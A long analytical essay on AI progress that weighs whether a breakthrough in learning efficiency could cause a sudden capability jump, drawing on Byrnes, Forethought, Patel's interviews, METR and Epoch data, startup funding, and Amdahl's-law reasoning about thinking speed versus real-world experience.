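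He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, but companies weren't spending billions of dollars a year to develop wheeled suitcases. His claim that language models have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge also looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has solved several open Erdős problems.

In a comment on the sample-efficiency essay, Byrnes says he expects low hardware needs mostly because of estimates of how much computation the brain does, and less because of sample efficiency. Attributing most of the data gap to people's prior knowledge would therefore weaken his case only a little.

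### Joining two kinds of memory

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* locates the unused resource inside the models. Their weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and the models also learn well in context, but what they learn there isn't saved to the weights. If developers changed that, models could build up skills over long tasks and learn from daily use, which the essay suggests could produce a step change in general ability.

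The overhang would be easier to release if developers could alter existing models instead of training new ones. Google's researchers tried this with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They replaced some of its fixed layers with layers that update at different speeds, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens, a thousandth the size of its original corpus. The altered model did better than ordinary in-context learning at learning new categories in sequence. This is encouraging, but learning a job requires much more than learning to sort things into categories.

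A reader of the essay pointed out that examples of continual learning are also scarce in training data, because books and documents seldom show somebody failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. Even a suitable network might therefore not become good at continual learning unless developers collected more examples or used reinforcement learning. Because of the cost of separate weights, the essay predicts that continual learning will first be used where many people share one update or a firm pays for its own copy.

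The essay's comparison with reinforcement learning suggests a faster trend rather than a jump. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 it doubled every four to five months, a speedup many people attribute to reinforcement learning. Doubling every seven months gives a 3.3-fold increase in a year, compared with 6.3-fold for doubling every four and a half months. After two years, the faster trend produces a task length almost four times that of the slower one, without a sudden jump in any single month.

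### An algorithm found in a data centre

Forethought expects AI systems to find the efficient algorithm during a software intelligence explosion. These systems could improve training from scratch, learning in context or synthetic data, or search for new approaches in parallel. Forethought thinks some combination would match or beat human sample efficiency on real work. But it is unsure about training from scratch, because nobody knows how much language models have improved at that.

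Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks could also work in a factory or a hospital, because learning algorithms generalise well even though the networks they train generalise badly. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for language but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to understand string theory. AI companies could test for transfer by developing a method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and a few physical tasks.

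The distinction is sound, but these examples are famous because they transferred. An algorithm also depends on assumptions about its tasks. AlphaZero needs the exact rules and a clear winner, so it could learn chess, shogi and Go but not how to run a shop. Testing an algorithm on many digital tasks would expose some hidden assumptions, but would be less likely to expose an assumption that feedback arrives quickly, because in most digital tasks it does.

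Forethought's expected speed also depends on whether software research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model is enough for AI-run research to keep accelerating. Fixed computing power would limit the number of experiments, and each new model might take months to train, but they argue that more efficient algorithms would ease both constraints. Their model doesn't require a single great discovery, and ordinary improvements could look like a sudden jump from outside if they came quickly enough.

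### Paying for data with computation

The main case against a jump comes from *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), the essay that Byrnes was answering. It attributes the gap to several causes, including people's prior knowledge, the small size of many models and the lack of practice inside learned simulators. Most of the remedies use more computation for each real example, so c rises along with g in the formula above. Developers could then learn more from scarce data but would have little surplus computing power to release. The essay's writer, who also wrote the continual-learning essay, thinks that training a human-level system would probably take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card could provide.

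A better learning rule could be an exception. Networks learn by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change, and the brain almost certainly does something else. But researchers designed the proposed biological alternatives for slow, noisy cells that exchange only local signals. Many of them run the network several times before each update or need extra helper networks, and none matches backpropagation on large models. Adam, the standard method for turning errors into weight changes, is still widely used after more than a decade of attempts to replace it. Muon, a newer method, is a real improvement, but a far smaller one than AI would need to learn as efficiently as people.

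The writer therefore expects developers to close most of the gap by combining known techniques, such as learned simulators, replay, synthetic data and continual learning. Progress would be uneven, and companies might have superhuman AI programmers well before they had agents with lasting memories.

This is a good account of the known methods, but it can't rule out an unknown one. It may also explain less than the writer believes. For language, even a very generous total of the known savings leaves a model like Llama 3 needing about 300 times as much text as a child, and nobody has shown that children's other senses make up the difference.

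Progress that comes from many partial improvements isn't always gradual either. If five changes each double efficiency on their own, efficiency rises in five steps to 32 times its starting level. If none of them works without the others, efficiency stays flat for years and then jumps 32-fold. One reader of the essay compared this to the long period before the transformer, when the ingredients existed but nobody had a plan for combining them.

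### How abrupt were earlier advances?

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a developer in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than one in 2012 to reach the same performance, but not necessarily less data. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the improvement came from.

They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. The changes partly duplicated each other's benefits, which is the opposite of five changes that work only together.

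Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, at several sizes. The transformers' advantage grew with computation.

| Comparison | Transformer's advantage in computation |
|---|---|
| Small models, easier target | 7.9 times |
| Small models, harder target | 29 times |
| Extrapolated to 2017 budgets | about 77 times |
| Extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 352 times |

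The last row is for an early transformer with a poor balance between size and data. Correcting the balance, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct, which is less than the full 22,000-fold improvement. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate very far beyond their experiments. Other studies have found little difference in how architectures scale.

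If the results are roughly right, algorithmic progress has been much less even than a yearly average suggests. At 2017 budgets, the transformer's gain was close to the hundredfold case. But the world did not change suddenly in 2017. GPT-3 came three years later and ChatGPT five years later, after developers had spent far more on computing power and assembled much larger corpora. Defenders of the overhang argument can reply that the delay came mostly from this work, which developers have now done. A second advance of the same size could show its full effect much sooner.

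Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a more recent example of how long adoption takes. As one reader of the sample-efficiency essay noted, it became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. Adoption took about a year even though developers already had the chips. They have to find settings that work for large models, write efficient software for their chips, build training tasks and test the result. A new learning algorithm might require more changes and might run badly on chips designed for transformers.

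The dependence of algorithmic progress on scale could make a sudden jump either less or more likely. Forethought acknowledges that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training budgets stopped growing, which could prevent a software intelligence explosion. For example, if software efficiency doubles 1.4 times whenever total research effort doubles, halving that gives 0.7, and progress on a fixed set of chips would slow down instead of speeding up. On the other hand, an algorithm that needs scale could look mediocre in small experiments and sit unused for years. The first company to try it in a large data centre would then get the whole benefit at once.

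### The companies betting on it

Investors are paying for attempts to find such an algorithm. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company estimates people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, and that it is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the company had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, though it had no product.

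Its founders' comments in October were also about getting more out of chips. They were writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, and one of them said that even 10% more performance per chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". That is probably true, but a company could get that extra performance without improving sample efficiency.

Jerry Tworek, who led work on the o1 and o3 reasoning models at OpenAI, left the company in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. The Decoder reports that he aims to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data, and that he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) attributes the hundredfold figure to information circulating on social media. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher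 Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the new company said at its public launch that it was developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also planned to automate its own research.

These are aims, and none of the reports includes a measured gain in data efficiency from either company. Core Automation's target is about 20 times the data saving that Kim and colleagues projected from their published experiments. Models that reached it would still need about 1,000 times as much language as a child.

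The valuations aren't strong evidence that a breakthrough is near either. If success would make a company worth $300 billion, investors can value it at $6 billion while believing it has only a 2% chance of succeeding.

### How to recognise a jump

A sudden rise in a benchmark score wouldn't be enough to show a breakthrough in sample efficiency, since part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from a better harness. A better test would hold the training data fixed, as the BabyLM contests do. A model trained on 100 million words would break with past results if it learned reliably from context and matched the grammar and common sense of a model trained on a hundred times more text.

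Researchers would then need to report both the data saved and the extra computation used, since g / c determines whether there is any surplus to release. They would also need to repeat the measurement at several dataset sizes. If a method cut the data needed by a factor of 3 at 100 million tokens and 9 at 10 billion, the same trend would give a factor of about 50 at 15 trillion. By contrast, the benefit of pretraining on cellular automata faded with scale. It would also matter whether the same method, with few changes, worked for language, games and robot arms.

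If progress were steady, different groups would keep publishing methods that each cut the data needed by a factor of two or three, and combining the methods would save less than the product of those factors. In a jump, a single method would replace several older ones, and rival companies would abandon training runs to adopt it.

In Byrnes's scenario, there might be no such warning in commercial products, because he expects the new systems to be obscure and unimpressive until less than two years before superintelligence. The signs would appear in small experiments. He points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. If a program starting from random weights created a grammatical language in this way, even clumsily, that would be better evidence for his forecast than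 a new record on any existing benchmark.

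## Is learning efficiency or thinking speed the limit that matters?

If nobody finds such an algorithm, developers will have to keep relying on speed, copies and training data, which current systems have in abundance. Researchers disagree about how much progress these can bring.

### The case that better learning is the missing piece

AI companies pay for training tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. He gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's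 next small task would need another round of training. Patel argues that people are valuable because they pick up hundreds of such tasks without a round of training for each.

A week earlier, in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever had told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who does very well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. He thinks another student who also does very well, but after only 100 hours, will probably have the better career. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning and not just better priors.

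That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because an old prior can help with a new task. Video games are also recent, but players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment took about eleven times as long to finish when they couldn't use what they knew about how objects look and behave.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to language models. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and don't change when events surprise them. He also thinks that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that learn from experience. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the company's target as a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20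 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

We can't infer from this gap alone how far away general intelligence is. Some people argue that it must be far away because no feasible amount of data or computing power can make up for such slow learning, especially in a world that keeps changing. Patel accepts much of this argument but still expects human-level AI within a decade or two, because he thinks researchers will solve the problem. He guesses that learning on the job will reach the human level in five to ten years. To conclude that human-level AI will take much longer, one must also assume that the solution is very hard to find.

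### The case that it may not matter

In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei told Patel that the difference in sample efficiency is a genuine puzzle but "probably doesn't matter". He placed pretraining between human evolution and human learning, so he didn't expect it to be as efficient as a child's learning. A trained model already knows more about most subjects than any one person, and it can learn more in context. Amodei thought this knowledge and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and gave roughly even odds of getting there within one to three years. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but thought AI could get most of the way to that goal without it.

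His answer to Patel's dilemma is that the training tasks are meant to help models generalise, not to install skills one by one. GPT models generalised well only after their training data widened from a narrow collection of fiction, for GPT-1, to a broad sample of the web, for GPT-2. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the tasks become more varied.

Patel said that a video editor at his business understands his taste and his audience after six months, and asked when a model could learn that. Amodei replied that a model could study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask questions. He said this already works in programming, where a new employee may take months to understand a company's code, while a model simply reads it. Patel objected that code is an unusually complete record of what a programmer needs to know, and that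 few other jobs have such a record.

Missing feedback is a bigger obstacle than the amount of text. The editor learns partly by trying a cut and seeing how Patel reacts, and no archive contains his reaction to a cut that nobody has tried. At Patel's own rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee comes across about two million words, or 2.7 million tokens, in six months (1,000 hours) of work. A million-token window would hold more than a third of that.

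Human learning may also be the wrong standard for judging AI. Nobody knows when a breakthrough in sample efficiency will come or what it will cost, while existing methods keep producing useful models with strengths that people lack. Companies therefore have good reason to keep improving those models, but whether the models can take over everything that people do is still an open question.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a stronger claim in November 2026. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he wrote that the remaining gaps are "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But know-how has to be learned, and by Chollet's definition a system that can't learn it efficiently lacks intelligence. Wang and Patel may therefore disagree more about what "intelligence" means than about the models.

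Wang's argument relies on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but news reports conflict about what was achieved. Raj writes that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed on 21 November to have proved it with Claude's help, and that other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes the hypothesis as unsolved and reports only that Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Either result would be impressive thinking, but finding a proof takes very little experience of the world, so neither is strong evidence about know-how.

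### How much experience can thinking replace?

Suppose a project needs 100 days of thought and 100 days of gathering experience. If a system thinks s times as fast as a person and needs 1/e as much experience, the project takes

100 / s + 100 / e

days. Thinking 100 times faster leaves 1 + 100 = 101 days. Learning from a tenth of the experience leaves 100 + 10 = 110. Both together leave 11. Even infinitely fast thinking can't bring the total below 100 days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

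Whether faster thinking or more efficient learning helps a project more depends on how the work is split between thought and experience. The splits in this table are invented, and each project takes a person 200 days.

| Project | Days of thought and experience | Thinking 100 times faster | A tenth of the experience | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 199 and 1 | 3 days | 199 days | 2 days |
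| An even mixture | 100 and 100 | 101 | 110 | 11 |
| Testing a drug | 10 and 190 | 190 | 29 | 19 |

Today's models often need more experience than people do. On the even mixture, a system that thinks 100 times faster but needs ten times as much experience would spend 1 day thinking and 1,000 days gathering experience, about five times as long as a person would take in total. Gathering the experience in ten places at once would cut the total to 101 days.

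The formula treats thought and experience as separate, but thinking can reduce the experience a project needs. In the card game, ideal observations identified one of 1,024 rules in 10 steps, while poor ones took at least 21. If extra thought improved a project's experiments that much, 100 days of experience would shrink to about 48, and a fast thinker would finish the even mixture in 49 days. More thought couldn't reduce the experience further, because even the best experiments must produce ten yes/no results to identify one of 1,024 rules.

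Speed can also make up for other weaknesses. Sutskever thinks people learn efficiently partly because they have a good value function, a sense of how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without finishing the game. But he says anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly". A fast enough machine could make up for that slowness. He doesn't say the same of generalisation, which he considers more fundamental.

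Long reasoning can also produce new worked answers for a model to train on, and many copies can try different approaches to the same problem. Both work best where thinking alone can show whether an answer is right. Sutton accepts that mathematics is like this, since a proof follows from its assumptions, but he says that "the empirical world has to be learned". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a system can verify its output, while checking a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may need an experiment, which takes longer.

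A simulator might supply some of the missing experience. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed said that to generate the right data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, somebody would already have to understand the problem. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and that it works well. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them against real roads, and that agents should instead learn their own simulators from experience.

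He concedes that simulated practice can save a lot of real driving, so "a big mistake" is too strong. A system still needs real experience to correct the simulator, but it may need far less than if it learned the whole skill on the road.

### What rose in 2026

AI capabilities rose quickly over the past year. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR's "time horizon", a measure of task length, was about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

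No developer of these models has shown that its model learns from anything like as little training data as a person does, so progress didn't require that kind of efficiency. But learning in context improved a great deal. Astra, for example, mastered most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. These gains therefore don't clearly show what speed and data can do without efficient learning of any kind.

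Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that most of the progress came from more and better data. He cited an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A company can copy a rival's data by collecting answers from its model, but it can't copy hidden training tricks that way, so he thinks catching up would be harder if tricks were driving progress. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and Patel suggested in his December essay that rivals might learn each other's methods through rumours, reverse engineering and hiring.

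Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025) gives another reason for caution about test scores: companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and buy new data that look almost identical to the test questions. Rising scores therefore show that developers can teach a model most things they decide to teach it. That is good evidence about common, checkable work, but it doesn't show whether a model placed in an unfamiliar office for six months would improve as much as a new employee does.

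### Existing jobs

Efficient learning helps in automating jobs that people already do, but developers can often replace it. Whether they can depends on how much of each job is the same everywhere. A developer can teach the common part once and spread the cost over every copy of the model, as Patel accepts. For the part that varies by workplace, such as one laboratory's slides, the model needs to learn on the spot or have very good notes.

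A model can have a large effect by doing only part of a job. If it does 80% of the hours and the rest can be separated from that work, one employee can do the work of five. At 95%, one employee can do the work of 20. Speed and training data might be enough to reach 80%, but going from 80% to 95%, which quadruples output per employee, may depend on learning each workplace's habits.

AI companies' low revenue is ambiguous evidence about what their models can do. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. Patel puts the world's wages at over $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times as much. He thinks revenue is low because the models lack abilities that every employee has. Otherwise, he argues, firms would adopt them quickly, since firms hire people all the time and an AI could read a company's files in minutes. Amodei thinks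 adoption is slow because large firms have to pass legal and security checks, rewrite old software and persuade managers. Both causes probably contribute. Patel's explanation fits better the more a job depends on unwritten knowledge, because approving the software wouldn't teach the model that knowledge.

### AI research

The AI companies hope to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel finds this "super implausible". Human researchers have been looking for a sample-efficient learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that systems without a child's ability to learn will find one, however many of them work on it.

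But a search can produce an ability that it lacks. Evolution can't learn from a few examples, yet it produced people who can. It took a very long time, so this shows only that an inefficient search can succeed, not that one will succeed soon. AI systems would have one large advantage, because sample efficiency is easy to measure on a small scale. They could train two small models on the same text and see which predicts new text better. The automated research system that designed Yang and colleagues' BabyLM entry already did something similar, though its gains were small.

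Engineering is the part of research where speed helps most. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that models will be superhuman within a few years at getting large groups of graphics chips to work together. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then become scarcer than good execution. His earlier essay gives an example of why ideas might be hard to automate. His team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics. They discovered this by luck, without any score to guide them.

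Measured gains are still hard to interpret. Amodei estimated in February that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up saves about a sixth of the total time. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets finished.

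Even forecasts of an explosion assume that fast-thinking AIs will spend much of their time waiting. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each working 40 times as fast as a person. They are equivalent to eight million workers, but a reader who defended the scenario in a reply to Interconnects puts the resulting speed-up in AI research at about 25-fold. In Davos, Amodei himself named chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model among the limits.

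Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, makes the most confident recent forecast. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models already help improve their successors but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

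They disagree about how closely AI research resembles mathematics. If small, cheap experiments can identify good ideas, many fast copies of an AI can try thousands of them, and human-level sample efficiency would help but isn't required. If the only way to tell whether most ideas work is through training runs that take months, a researcher gets few examples to learn from, so sample efficiency matters much more.

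### Superintelligence in new fields

Whether quality superintelligence requires efficient learning depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Sutskever pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. That makes efficient learning part of his definition, while Bostrom doesn't mention learning in his.

On Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on whether a new field's important facts follow from known ones. When they do, as in mathematics, a system that needs a lot of data to learn can still make a lot of progress. But with a new disease, the first few patients may be the only evidence.

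Running many copies of a model can make up for some inefficient learning. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of one model could each learn a different job and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do. The merged model might be superintelligent in practice even if each copy learned no better than a person. Pooling would also help with rare problems. A consultant who handles 500 cases in a career has about a 5% chance of seeing a problem that comes up once in 10,000 cases. A million pooled cases would contain about 100 examples of it, enough for a system that needs 100 examples to learn. Patel expects the benefit to shrink as more copies join, because the millionth consultant will rarely see anything that the others missed. Pooling also can't help with a problem that has come up only once.

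Faster thinking also might not produce new concepts. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports a Google DeepMind analysis which estimates that the world's effective computing power for AI could grow tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in ten years. But according to the analysis, even a very large rise in the number and speed of AI agents wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, and it remains an open question whether AI systems can invent truly new concepts instead of recombining old ones. Hassabis expressed a similar doubt in Davos, saying that coming up with the right question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that "one or two missing ingredients" may remain.

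Suppose a field needs a new concept, and each attempt by a model has a one in a million chance of producing it. A person with the same odds who made one attempt a day would probably never succeed. Ten million fast attempts would produce it about ten times, so speed can make up for low-quality attempts if the chance of success is above zero and the system can recognise a success. But if the system also accepts 1% of the wrong ideas, the ten good ones will be hidden among 100,000 bad ones. A proof checker could sort them overnight in mathematics, but in medicine somebody would have to test them on patients.
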